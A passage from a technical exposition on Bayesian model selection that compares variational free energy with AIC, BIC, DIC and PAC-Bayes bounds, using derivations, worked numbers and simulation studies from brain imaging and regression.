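| 0.2 | 200 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 0.421 | 0.430 | 0.451 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.356 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.276 | 0.282 | 0.289 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.225 |

The models selected by free energy predicted about as well as AIC's with fewer predictors, and better than BIC's. On four real classification data sets, with 1,000 training examples each, free energy again selected models smaller than AIC's and larger than BIC's, and their error rates were between those of the other two. On the molecule data, for example, the error rates were 8.6% for AIC, 10.2% for free energy and 12.2% for BIC.

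The results for one of the four, on company bankruptcies, need some caution. To balance the classes, Zhang and Yang added ten copies of each bankrupt company before drawing the training set, so copies of the same company could be in both the training and the test data. AIC had the lowest error rate there but the highest test loss.

Free energy need not lie between AIC and BIC. For probit regression with nearly uncorrelated, standardised predictors, Zhang and Yang's formula implies that the free energy penalty for a small coefficient exceeds BIC's by roughly the log of the prior standard deviation. The free energy penalty is therefore smaller than BIC's only if that standard deviation is below about 1. With a standard deviation of 10, it should be larger by 2.30 nats per coefficient. The results for the larger models in the table therefore suggest a narrower prior, or effects that the large-sample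 formula omits.

Simulations with heavy-tailed noise also support the growth rate, though not the exact constants. *A Generalized Tangent Approximation based Variational Inference Framework for Strongly Super-Gaussian Likelihoods* (2025) plots the difference between the bound and the log-likelihood at the true parameters against $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, and the result is a nearly perfect straight line.

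Computing the free energy can also introduce error. The usual algorithm improves one factor of $q$ at a time, and if it stops early, the score is too high. Zhang and Yang proved that this procedure converges quickly from a starting point near the true parameters. Updating all the factors at once can make the algorithm diverge. For example, with three parameters whose information matrix has correlations of $\tfrac23$, each simultaneous update can multiply the error in the means by $-\tfrac43$.

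### Tuning a model with the bound

The theorem applies to comparisons among a fixed list of models as the data set grows. Researchers also use variational free energy to set continuous quantities, such as the noise variance, on a data set of fixed size. In that case, a factorised $q$ can distort the fitted model itself.

In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) proved that, for linear regression, updating the signal strength and noise variance with a factorised $q$ gives a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the same updates under the exact posterior. The model then underfits the training data.

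This happens because a factorised $q$ ignores correlations between the coefficients. It underestimates the variance of each coefficient but, averaged over the training inputs, overestimates the variance of the predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) also proved this. In the regression above with two predictors and 20 observations, the variances of the 20 fitted values sum to 1.64 under the exact posterior and 1.90 under the factorised $q$. The two predictors mostly rise and fall together, so predictions depend mainly on the sum of the coefficients, which has a larger variance under the factorised $q$ than under the exact posterior. The update for the noise variance adds the predictive variance to the squared residuals, so it overestimates the noise.

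Other approximations have the opposite bias. Harvey and colleagues also tried a $q$ that represents uncertainty in only some directions and almost none in the rest, and it overestimated the signal and overfitted. In their simulations, with 20 data points and 1,024 features, both biases shrank as $q$ became flexible enough to match the exact posterior. They also found that more data reduced the problem.

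### The condition on the information matrix

Zhang and Yang's result requires $J$ to be invertible, because both constants contain $\log|J|$ and are infinite if the determinant is zero. This happens when a researcher fits four clusters to data from three, since the fourth cluster can duplicate another or have zero weight. Zhang and Yang exclude such cases from the theorem, but they simulated some with known cluster weights and 100 observations. The free energy, BIC and the evidence all selected the same number of clusters. Wang and Yang (2024) prove in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* that the free energy can still find the right number of clusters in such cases, although it no longer matches the leading penalty in the evidence.

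## What single objective contains both criteria, and does AIC belong in it?

Variational free energy is one case of a more general objective, which adds the expected loss under a distribution over parameters to a multiple of that distribution's KL divergence from a prior. BIC approximates the lowest value of this objective under a fixed prior. AIC also adds a complexity term to a loss, but it estimates how well the fitted model will predict, not this lowest value, and no fixed prior makes the two equal at every sample size.

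### The general form

Let $L(\theta)$ be the total loss of the parameter setting $\theta$ on the data. It can be minus the log-likelihood, but it can also be something else, such as the number of examples a classifier gets wrong. For a prior $p(\theta)$ and a positive number $\beta$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_\beta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)] + \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

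The larger $\beta$ is, the less it costs to move $q$ away from the prior. To find the best $q$, define

$$q_\beta(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-\beta L(\theta)}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \int p(\theta)\,e^{-\beta L(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta L(\theta) = \log p(\theta) - \log q_\beta(\theta) - \log Z_\beta$. Putting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$\mathcal{J}_\beta(q) = \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) - \frac1\beta\log Z_\beta$$

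Only the divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = q_\beta$. So $q_\beta$ is the minimiser, and the lowest value is $-\tfrac1\beta\log Z_\beta$. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) calls $q_\beta$ the Gibbs posterior. The name comes from statistical physics, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\beta=1$, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary posterior and the objective is the variational free energy, whose minimum is the Bayes free energy. BIC fits the general form because it approximates this minimum. The approximation is close if the prior contains as much information as one observation.

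The running example shows the effect of $\beta$. M1 again has a free mean with a prior variance of 1:

| β | Standard deviation of the Gibbs posterior | Average misfit above the best fit | KL to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.302 | 4.562 | 0.761 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.495 | 1.832 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 2.975 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 4.125 |

As $\beta$ grows, the Gibbs posterior concentrates around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The misfit approaches its minimum, but the divergence grows without limit, by about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in $\beta$.

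A point estimate therefore has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, because it puts all its probability on one value, to which the prior gives probability zero. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) defines the divergence as infinite whenever $q$ has no density with respect to the prior. If the prior is discrete, the divergence is finite. In the earlier example, being certain of one of the two coins gave a divergence of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. A computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits can represent only finitely many values, but with a uniform prior over those bit patterns, each exact parameter would still add 22.2 nats.

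### The objective as a code length

An efficient code uses $-\log p$ nats for an outcome of probability $p$, where one bit is 0.693 nats. In the two-part code of minimum message length, described earlier, a sender sends a parameter value, then the data encoded using that value. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length originally worked the same way.

The sender has to decide how precisely to state the parameter. Each extra decimal place costs 2.30 nats, but rounding too coarsely makes the data harder to encode. With a grid of spacing $\delta$, stating the value costs $-\log\big(p(\hat\theta)\,\delta\big)$, and rounding adds $nJ\delta^2/24$ nats to the misfit on average, where $J$ is the curvature per observation. The sum is lowest at

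$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{12}{nJ}}$$

The best precision is thus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and stating $k$ parameters to that precision adds about $\tfrac k2\log n$ to the description length. *Model Order Selection Based on Information Theoretic Criteria* (2019) notes that BIC and minimum description length coincide in large samples.

For M1 the best spacing is 0.35. Stating the mean takes 2.00 nats and rounding adds 0.50, for a total of 2.50. The corresponding penalty in the Bayes free energy is only 2.33. The two-part code is longer because several neighbouring grid values would encode the data almost equally well, and the sender uses nats to specify one of them.

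Bits-back coding recovers this waste. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used the idea in 1993 to measure the description length of a neural network's weights. The sender picks $\theta$ at random from $q$, using bits from some other message that also has to be sent. The receiver decodes $\theta$ and the data, works out the same $q$ from the data, and reads off which bits must have produced that choice. Those bits have travelled for free, so the sender can subtract them. The average net cost is

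$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(\theta) - \log p(y\mid\theta) + \log q(\theta)\big] = F(q)$$

which is the variational free energy. For continuous parameters, a finer grid raises the cost of stating $\theta$ and the refund by the same amount, so the precision no longer matters.

In the coin example, a two-part code that specifies the 0.8 coin uses 0.693 nats for the coin and 0.223 for the toss, or 0.916 in total. With bits-back coding and the posterior as $q$, specifying the coin still takes 0.693 nats and the toss takes 0.404 on average, but the receiver recovers 0.666. The net code length is 0.431 nats, the Bayes free energy.

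### The objective as a bound on test error

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") reaches the same objective without assuming that any model is true or that the prior expresses a belief. Let $r(\theta)$ be the average loss on $n$ independent training examples and $R(\theta)$ the expected loss on a new example, where each example's loss lies between 0 and 1.

For one fixed $\theta$, Alquier starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for any $\lambda>0$ the average of $e^{\lambda(R(\theta)-r(\theta))}$ over training sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$. The bound must also cover parameters that somebody chose after seeing the data. To get there, average the inequality over a prior fixed in advance. The identity behind the general objective then turns the logarithm of this average into a maximum over every possible $q$:

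$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda(R-r)}\big] = \max_q\Big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[R-r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, finishes the proof. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every $q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[r(\theta)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}$$

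Multiplying by $n$ turns the terms that depend on $q$ into the general objective, with $\beta=\lambda/n$. The Gibbs posterior therefore gives the lowest bound.

Suppose a classifier has an average training error of 5% on 10,000 examples and a KL divergence of 50 nats. With $\lambda=2{,}000$ and 95% confidence, its test error is at most 10.1%. If the KL divergence were 5,000 nats, no choice of $\lambda$ would bring the bound below 55%. The bound does not include the parameter count, so it can be informative even for a model that fits its training data exactly.

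In this example $\beta$ is 0.2, so the best $q$ is wider than it would be with $\beta=1$. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) shows that replacing the Gibbs posterior with a simpler $q$ preserves the guaranteed rate of convergence if the KL divergence between the two distributions is small enough.

Wang and Yang connect these bounds to BIC. Under stronger conditions on how the loss varies, the gap shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the main term of the bound is an integral like $Z_\beta$. In a regular model, Laplace's method gives

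$$-\frac1\beta\log Z_\beta \approx L(\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2\beta}\log n$$

which is BIC when $\beta=1$ and the loss is minus the log-likelihood. They conclude that choosing the model with the best trade-off between fit and complexity is the same as choosing the one with the tightest bound. That gives BIC a justification in terms of prediction, though a weaker one than AIC's. A bound is a guarantee about the worst plausible case, and the model with the lowest guarantee need not have the lowest test error.

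### Which prior would produce AIC?

AIC penalizes each parameter by 1 nat at every sample size. A 1-nat code can distinguish only about 2.7 values, which is far too coarse for a parameter that ten thousand observations have estimated precisely. However, a narrow enough prior can reduce the code length for a parameter to 1 nat.

Take a normal likelihood and a normal prior whose covariance is $c$ times the sampling covariance of the estimate. If the prior is centred on the fitted value, the evidence is the maximised likelihood times $(1+c)^{-k/2}$, so the penalty is exactly

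$$\frac k2\log(1+c)$$

This equals $k$ when $c = e^2-1 \approx 6.39$. The prior variance for M1 is then 0.064, and M1 scores 1.00 nats better than M0, the same as under AIC. But nobody could hold this prior before seeing the data, and the same is true of the BIC prior centred on the estimate.

A prior centred on zero avoids that problem. George and Foster (2000), in *Calibration and Empirical Bayes Variable Selection*, showed that AIC, BIC and similar criteria each select the most probable model under particular settings of such a prior. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001), in *The Practical Implementation of Bayesian Model Selection*, give the calculation for regression with known noise variance. If each predictor has a prior probability $w$ of belonging in the model, the posterior ranks models in the same order as a penalised fit. On the half scale, the penalty per parameter is

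$$\frac{1+c}{2c}\Big\{\log(1+c) + 2\log\frac{1-w}{w}\Big\}$$

With $w=\tfrac12$, the penalty is 1 nat at $c\approx3.92$. It is close to $\tfrac12\log n$ at $c=n$, which is the unit-information prior.

The published versions use different scales. Chipman and colleagues write the penalty on the doubled scale, so their value for AIC is 2. Maruyama and George (2011), in *Fully Bayes Factors with a Generalized g-Prior*, use the half scale but still give 2 for AIC, when by their own formula it should be 1. Using 2 in that formula gives $c\approx49$, a prior variance more than twelve times too large for AIC.

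In the running example, $c=3.92$ means a prior variance of 0.039 for M1's mean. The difference in Bayes free energy is then

$$\tfrac12\log 4.92 - 2.00\times\frac{3.92}{4.92} = -0.80$$

while AIC gives −1.00. The prior reproduces AIC's choice but shrinks every margin to 80% of AIC's, because a prior centred on zero pulls the estimate away from the best fit.

The difficulty with $c=3.92$ is that the prior narrows as the data accumulate. The prior variance is $c$ times the sampling variance, which falls as $1/n$, so the prior stays fixed when $c=n$. With $c=3.92$, the prior's standard deviation is always about two standard errors, so using it means expecting the effect to be on the edge of what the data can detect, however many observations there are.

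Changing something else in the objective does not help. A researcher could keep the prior variance of M1's mean at 1 and favour M1 in advance, or raise $\beta$, which treats each observation as if it had occurred several times. The table gives the value of each setting that reproduces AIC's threshold of 1 nat, with the other two left at their usual values:

| n | Prior standard deviation | Prior probability of M1 | β |
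|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.198 | 79% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 97% | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 99.7% | 7.9 |

All three have to change with the sample size. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (2012) rules this out for the prior probabilities of models, because a belief held before seeing the data should not depend on how many observations will be collected. It therefore calls AIC "prohibited". The same objection applies to the width of the parameter prior.

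George and Foster estimated $c$ and $w$ from the data instead of recommending either fixed setting, so the penalty adapts to how many predictors matter and how strongly. According to Chipman and colleagues, this performed well in simulations over a much wider range of true models than any fixed penalty did. The resulting prior explicitly depends on the data, and its penalty can be near AIC's in one problem and near BIC's in another.

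### Akaike's own Bayesian reading

Akaike thought that AIC did have a Bayesian meaning. In papers from the late 1970s, he proposed correcting a model's maximised likelihood for its bias, treating the result, $e^{-\mathrm{AIC}}$, as the likelihood of the whole model, and then applying Bayes' theorem to the models. With equal prior probabilities, this gives M1 a posterior probability of 73% in the running example and M0 27%. The same calculation with BIC gives M1 42%.

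In 1983 Akaike also argued that AIC and Bayes factors agree in large samples. Kass and Raftery answered that the two agree only if the prior is about as precise as the likelihood, so the prior must again shrink as the sample grows.

That prior can be defended, because researchers often choose the sample size to suit the effect they expect. A trial looking for a small effect, for example, enrols many patients. Across many studies, large or small, effects may therefore tend to lie within a few standard errors of zero. Larger data sets also encourage researchers to add finer effects to their models. In 2004, Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson defended a related prior, which they called "savvy". It gives models probabilities that depend on $n$ and $k$, and for M1 at a hundred observations it gives 79%, as in the table above.

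This defence is reasonable for a collection of studies, but it fails within a single study. Someone who has 100 observations and then collects another 9,900 would have to make the original prior ten times narrower, even though they had learned nothing new about what was plausible at the start.

LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, reach a similar prior from physics, treating the sample size as an inverse temperature. For a regular model, the free energy per observation then contains the term $\tfrac{k}{2n}\log n$, apart from a constant that depends on the prior. The corresponding energy is the derivative of the total free energy with respect to sample size, and it contains only $\tfrac{k}{2n}$. This term is the average loss from predicting one more observation with estimated parameters, and they identify it as the quantity behind AIC,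 so on this account AIC's penalty comes from the derivative of the free energy, while BIC's comes from the free energy itself.

They also propose a prior that gives equal weight to every distribution the data could distinguish. They simulated data from each of five models. Under a conventional uninformative prior, a normal model with no free parameters had a posterior probability of 1 whichever model had produced the data, which is the most extreme form of Bartlett's paradox. Under their prior, the model that generated the data had the highest posterior probability. In large samples the method agrees with a comparison based on leave-one-out prediction, as AIC does. But more data make more distributions distinguishable, so this prior also changes with $n$.

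### Fit plus optimism

It is more natural to read AIC's penalty as Akaike first derived it, as an estimate of the gap between the training score and the test score. Statisticians call this gap optimism. The deviance information criterion (DIC), which David Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced in 2002, estimates optimism from a posterior. If $\bar\theta$ is the posterior mean, then on the half scale

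$$\mathrm{DIC} = -\log p(y\mid\bar\theta) + p_D, \qquad p_D = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big] + \log p(y\mid\bar\theta)\Big)$$

The effective number of parameters, $p_D$, is twice the average loss of fit when the parameters are drawn from the posterior instead of set to its mean. In a regular model that loss is half a nat per parameter, so $p_D$ approaches $k$ and DIC approaches AIC. The loss is doubled because AIC's penalty covers both the training gain and the test loss, and DIC substitutes the posterior's spread for both.

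Kunz, Trotta and Parkinson, in *Measuring the effective complexity of cosmological models*, show how $p_D$ relates to the KL divergence. Take the average of $\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}$ over the posterior, which is the divergence from posterior to prior, and subtract it from the value of the same expression at the posterior mean. Doubling the result gives $p_D$. For M1 with a prior variance of 1, the two values are 2.327 and 1.832, so $p_D$ is 0.990. The subtraction removes the evidence, and with it most of the effect of the prior:

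| Prior standard deviation | p_D | DIC, M1 minus M0 | Bayes free energy, M1 minus M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −1.04 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −1.01 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +2.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +7.21 |

DIC stays close to AIC's −1.00 throughout, while the Bayes free energy changes by almost 8 nats, which reverses the model choice. DIC is stable because it estimates prediction error, and a very wide prior barely affects predictions from a hundred observations.

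In a linear model, Kunz and colleagues find that each direction in parameter space adds $1/(1+\sigma_i^2)$ to the effective number of parameters, where $\sigma_i$ is the width of the likelihood in that direction divided by the width of the prior. This contribution is close to 1 when the data determine the direction well and close to 0 when they leave it unconstrained, whereas AIC would add a penalty of 1 nat in either case.

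The effective number measures how many parameters the data can constrain, which may be more than are needed to fit them. Kunz and colleagues generated ten nearly noiseless points from a polynomial with six coefficients and fitted polynomials of increasing size. The evidence was highest at six coefficients, but the effective number kept rising until about ten. With only four points, both levelled off at four. They also found that measurements of the cosmic microwave background could constrain at least seven parameters, although the standard model of cosmology needed only six.

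DIC relies on the posterior mean being a sensible summary of the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks, its mean can fall between them, where the fit is very poor, and $p_D$ can then be negative. Kunz and colleagues give the same warning for long, curved posteriors. Like AIC, DIC also assumes that the model contains the true distribution, and it tends to choose models that are too large.

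### The lowest value and the test loss

The general objective can produce AIC's penalty without any shrinking prior, but as a property of the minimiser. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) proves an exact formula for the optimism of parameters drawn from the Gibbs posterior. For the total loss, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\big] = \frac{I_{\mathrm{SKL}}}{\beta}$$

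The symmetrised KL information, $I_{\mathrm{SKL}}$, measures how strongly the parameters depend on the training data. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, plus the same divergence in the other direction.

Chen and colleagues apply this formula to model selection. With log loss and $\beta=1$, the symmetrised information in a regular model approaches $k$ as $n$ grows, which is AIC's penalty. The divergence from posterior to prior grows as $\tfrac k2\log n$, which is BIC's penalty. For M1 with a prior variance of 1 and data whose true variance is 1, the symmetrised information is 0.990 nats, the same as $p_D$, and the divergence from posterior to prior is 1.832 nats.

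Both penalties therefore measure information: the divergence to the prior is how far this data set moved the researcher's beliefs, while the symmetrised information is how much the fitted parameters would vary with the data set. The latter depends on the unknown source of the data, so AIC has to estimate it.

Only the penalty matches AIC exactly. Parameters drawn from the posterior fit both the training data and new data about half a nat per parameter worse than the maximum-likelihood estimate does. Estimated this way, M1's expected test loss is therefore about 0.5 nats lower than M0's, compared with 1.00 under AIC.

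AIC estimates the test loss of the fitted model. It has the same "loss plus complexity" form as variational free energy, but it is not a free energy in any useful sense, because the two would match only under a prior that changes with the sample size.

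## How differently do the three scores choose on finite data?

When the signal is weak, AIC and BIC favour the smaller model, while free energy scores the two models almost equally. AIC and BIC can also miss an extra parameter that free energy detects, because only free energy penalises a model for needing implausible parameter values. Free energy is therefore reliable only if its prior and its approximation to the posterior are good, and in nonlinear models the approximation can be off by tens of nats.

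### Twelve regressors or nine

Penny based his first test on a brain-imaging experiment in which people looked at faces under four conditions. The full model was a regression that described the response at one point in the brain with 12 regressors, three per condition. The smaller model left out one condition and kept nine regressors. To simulate each series of 351 data points, Penny drew the coefficients from a normal prior centred on zero and added noise. He then fitted both models, and repeated this 1,000 times at each noise level. He treated the prior and the noise variance as known, so in this linear model the variational free energy equals the Bayes free energy exactly.

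When the noise was much stronger than the signal, the difference in free energy between the models approached zero, whichever model had produced the data. BIC, and to a lesser extent AIC, favoured the smaller model even when the larger one was true. Penny measured fit at the posterior mean, which stays near zero when the data carry little information, so the extra regressors hardly changed the fit. The smaller model therefore led by the penalty for three parameters, which is 3 nats under AIC and 8.79 under BIC. Read as a Bayes factor, BIC's lead gives odds of about 6,600 to 1 for the smaller model, even though the data contain almost no information.

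AIC's penalty is also too large for its own purpose here. It corrects for the overfitting of a maximum-likelihood estimate, but coefficients that the prior holds near zero hardly overfit. DIC's effective number of parameters would be close to zero here. With a stronger signal the bias disappeared, and AIC and BIC detected the extra regressors too.

Penny then fixed the signal's standard deviation at half the noise's and varied the sample size from 32 to 512. The penalties for the three extra regressors were:

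| Data points | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.00 | 7.12 | 5.20 |
| 351 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 8.79 |
| 512 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 9.36 |

When the larger model was true, free energy, AIC and AICc gave it similar support. Free energy did slightly better in small samples, and AIC and AICc did slightly better in large ones. BIC tended to favour the smaller model. When the smaller model was true, that model's lead grew with the sample size under free energy and BIC but not under AIC. Three useless regressors improve the maximum-likelihood fit by 1.5 nats on average at any sample size, so AIC's average lead for the smaller model stays near 1.5 nats.

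Penny found no good reason to prefer AICc to AIC. At small sample sizes, AICc's heavier penalty helped when the smaller model was true and hurt when the larger one was. But AICc corrects mainly for having to estimate the noise variance, which was known in this test, so the result is weak evidence about AICc in ordinary regression.

### Two networks that differ in one connection

The second test used dynamic causal models, which use differential equations to describe how brain regions influence one another and how their activity produces the scanner's signal. Penny took three regions from a study of speech: P and A, in the posterior and anterior temporal lobe, and a frontal region, F. Sound enters the network at P. In the smaller model, intelligible speech changes the strength of the connection from P to F. In the larger model, it can also change the connection from P to A. Each region had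 488 data points.

Penny drew the strengths of these speech effects from their prior, made them positive, and kept the other parameters at values estimated from one person's scans. He simulated 50 data sets at each noise level and reported the median difference between the models. When the smaller model was true, the results resembled those of the regression. When the larger model was true, free energy identified it, but AIC and BIC did not, even when the signal was strong.

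To find out why, Penny examined fits to data whose signal had twice the standard deviation of the noise. The larger model fitted only slightly better, because a very strong connection from F to A compensated in the smaller one. Speech already changed the signal reaching F, and this connection passed the change on to A. Its fitted strength was typically about 1.5 in the smaller model, compared with 0.3 in the larger one.

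The prior for the connection was normal, centred almost at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The complexity term in free energy includes half the squared distance between each estimate and its prior mean, measured in prior standard deviations. An estimate of 1.5 is three standard deviations from the mean and adds about 4.5 nats, while an estimate of 0.3 adds about 0.2. AIC and BIC add the same penalty for both estimates.

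The real recordings were much noisier, with a signal a fifth as large as the noise. On these, free energy favoured the larger model by 0.11 nats, a Bayes factor of 1.12. Penny called this difference negligible and recommended choosing the simpler model when the scores do not clearly favour either candidate. Even in the simulations, the smaller network's lead in free energy reached 3 nats, the usual threshold for a clear difference, only when the signal was ten times as large as the noise.

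### How much of the result comes from the prior

The regression test favours free energy because the coefficients came from the same prior that the score uses, and the score was the exact Bayes free energy. If each model is true half the time and its parameters come from its prior, no rule makes fewer mistakes on average than choosing the model with the higher evidence. The simulation therefore measures how far AIC and BIC fall short of that rule when the prior is right, but doesn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. Penny reported average score differences, not how often each score picked the true model.

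The network test is less circular, since most of the parameters came from real data. Its result still depends on a prior that made the compensating connection implausible. Keeping the two fitted values at 1.5 and 0.3 and changing only the width of a prior centred on zero gives:

| Prior standard deviation of the connection | Extra charge for 1.5 over 0.3, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 (Penny's prior) | 4.3 |
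| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 |

Penny's priors gave the speech effects a standard deviation of 2. If the prior on the connection from F to A had been equally wide, the extra penalty would almost have vanished. If connections of 1.5 were common in real brains, the narrower prior would penalize models that described them correctly.

Removing a parameter is itself a change of prior, as Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, explain. The smaller model is the larger one with a prior that fixes some parameters at zero. If the priors on the other parameters stay the same and are independent of these, the Bayes factor follows from the larger model alone. In the running example, with a prior variance of 1, this reproduces the earlier result:

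$$\frac{p(y\mid\mathrm{M0})}{p(y\mid\mathrm{M1})} = \frac{p(\mu=0\mid y,\mathrm{M1})}{p(\mu=0\mid\mathrm{M1})} = \frac{0.553}{0.399} = 1.39$$

The numerator is the posterior density at zero and the denominator is the prior density there. Widening the prior lowers the denominator and barely changes the numerator, so the ratio rises in favour of M0. Anyone who uses free energy to choose a model should therefore report the prior widths too, and preferably repeat the comparison with other widths.

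Penny conceded that the prior variances implicitly set the penalty for each kind of connection, and suggested estimating them from data. *Bayesian model reduction and empirical Bayes for group (DCM) studies* (Friston, Litvak and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to do this for groups of subjects, in which a linear model of the whole group informs the estimates for each person. This replaces a guess about plausible connection strengths with evidence from the other subjects, but it requires data from a group.

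### Requiring AIC and BIC to agree

Penny and colleagues had adopted a different rule in 2004 because they were worried about priors. They accepted one network over another only if both AIC and BIC favoured it by more than 3 nats. *Hierarchical Processing of Auditory Objects in Humans* explains that both are consulted because BIC favours simpler models and AIC is biased towards more complex ones. A choice that both criteria support therefore seems safe from either bias.

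The rule treats the two models unequally. AIC can favour a smaller model by at most the difference in parameter count, provided the larger model fits at least as well. That limit is 1 nat for Penny's two networks and 3 for his regressions, so the smaller model could never satisfy the rule in either case, however much data supported it. The larger network could, but with $n=488$ it would have to fit more than 6.1 nats better, because BIC's penalty for the extra connection is 3.1 nats and the rule requires a further 3. In the simulations where the smaller network compensated, neither criterion identified the larger one, so the rule could not have either.

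The rule is cautious and often leaves the choice between models undecided. That is useful when a false claim would do serious harm, but an undecided result is not evidence that the models are equally good.

Psychologists use looser versions. *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect* reports both criteria "to be conservative", for the same reason. *Comparing the ability of the IAT and of the SC-IAT* considers both but follows AIC whenever they disagree, so BIC never changes the choice, though reporting it can show readers that the choice depends on the penalty.

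### Free energy against slower estimates of the evidence

Several other comparisons favour the variational score. Penny cites earlier work in which researchers preferred it to BIC for autoregressive models and hidden Markov models. Rosa and colleagues report that it outperformed both AIC and BIC in simulations with graphical models, and that its results came close to those of a much slower sampling method.

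Sampling also shows where free energy misestimates the log evidence. *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models* compares free energy with an estimate built from the Gibbs posteriors described earlier. The method raises $\beta$ from 0, where the Gibbs posterior is the prior, to 1, where it is the ordinary posterior. It averages the log-likelihood at each of 64 steps, and the area under the resulting curve estimates the log evidence.

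On 200 simulated data sets from five networks, free energy picked the right network 199 times and thermodynamic integration 198 times. The two methods differed much more on real recordings from an experiment on attention to motion. The table gives each network's lead over the worst one, in nats:

| Network | Lead by free energy | Lead by thermodynamic integration | Evidence missed by free energy |
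|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 (nonlinear) | 15.2 | 43.5 | 45.7 |

A shortfall of about 17 nats does not affect the comparison if it is the same for every model. The nonlinear network's shortfall was far larger, which cut its lead over the third network from 28.7 nats to 1.8. Both methods ranked the networks in the same order, but the difference in free energy between the best two was too small to separate them by the 3-nat threshold. The free energy estimates also varied widely when the algorithm started from different parameter values, which suggests that it got stuck in local optima.

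Penny and Sengupta (2016), in *Annealed Importance Sampling for Neural Mass Models*, found a similar imbalance in simulated recordings from two connected brain regions. Their sampling method moves from prior to posterior through 512 intermediate distributions. It favored the true model by 271.9 nats over one without the backward connection, while free energy favored it by 235.7. Free energy underestimated the log evidence by 39.0 nats for the true model but by only 2.9 for the smaller one. Its parameter estimates also had about twice the error of those from sampling.

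Restarting the free-energy algorithm 240 times, which took about as long as the sampling, changed the difference between the models by no more than 0.1 nats. Restarts can share the same error, so their agreement is weak reassurance. However, the free-energy algorithm took 22 seconds to fit the true model, while sampling took 88 minutes.

In both studies the shortfall was larger for the more complex model, so the approximation biased the comparison against it. This did not change which model was chosen in either study, but it could have if the scores had been closer.

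### A variational score for latent regression

The choice can also depend on how researchers turn the same approximate posterior into a score. Zens and Steel (2025), in *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models*, study regressions in which an unobserved normal score $z$ lies behind each outcome, such as a yes-or-no answer or a count. Bayes' theorem gives the evidence at any single point as the joint probability of data, scores and parameters divided by the posterior density. Zens and Steel put $q$ in place of the unknown posterior and use its means $\hat z$ and $\hat\theta$ as the point. On the half scale, their criterion is

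$$\mathrm{VBC} = -\log\frac{p(y\mid\hat z)\,p(\hat z\mid\hat\theta)\,p(\hat\theta)}{q(\hat z)\,q(\hat\theta)}$$

Free energy averages the same logarithm over $q$, whereas the new criterion evaluates it at one point. The new criterion's error therefore comes only from the error of $q$ at that point, but the criterion is not a bound, so it can be too high or too low.

Zens and Steel simulated four kinds of outcome with 250 to 50,000 observations and ten candidate predictors (1,024 possible models), and repeated each setting 40 times. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability assigned to including a predictor and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. The new criterion averaged 0.0139 and free energy 0.0141. The two coincide for yes-or-no outcomes, and the new criterion's clearest gain came with one of the count models in small samples. They did not test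 the new criterion against AIC or BIC, but their prior on the coefficients carries as much information as one observation, so the criterion's penalty should be close to BIC's in large samples.

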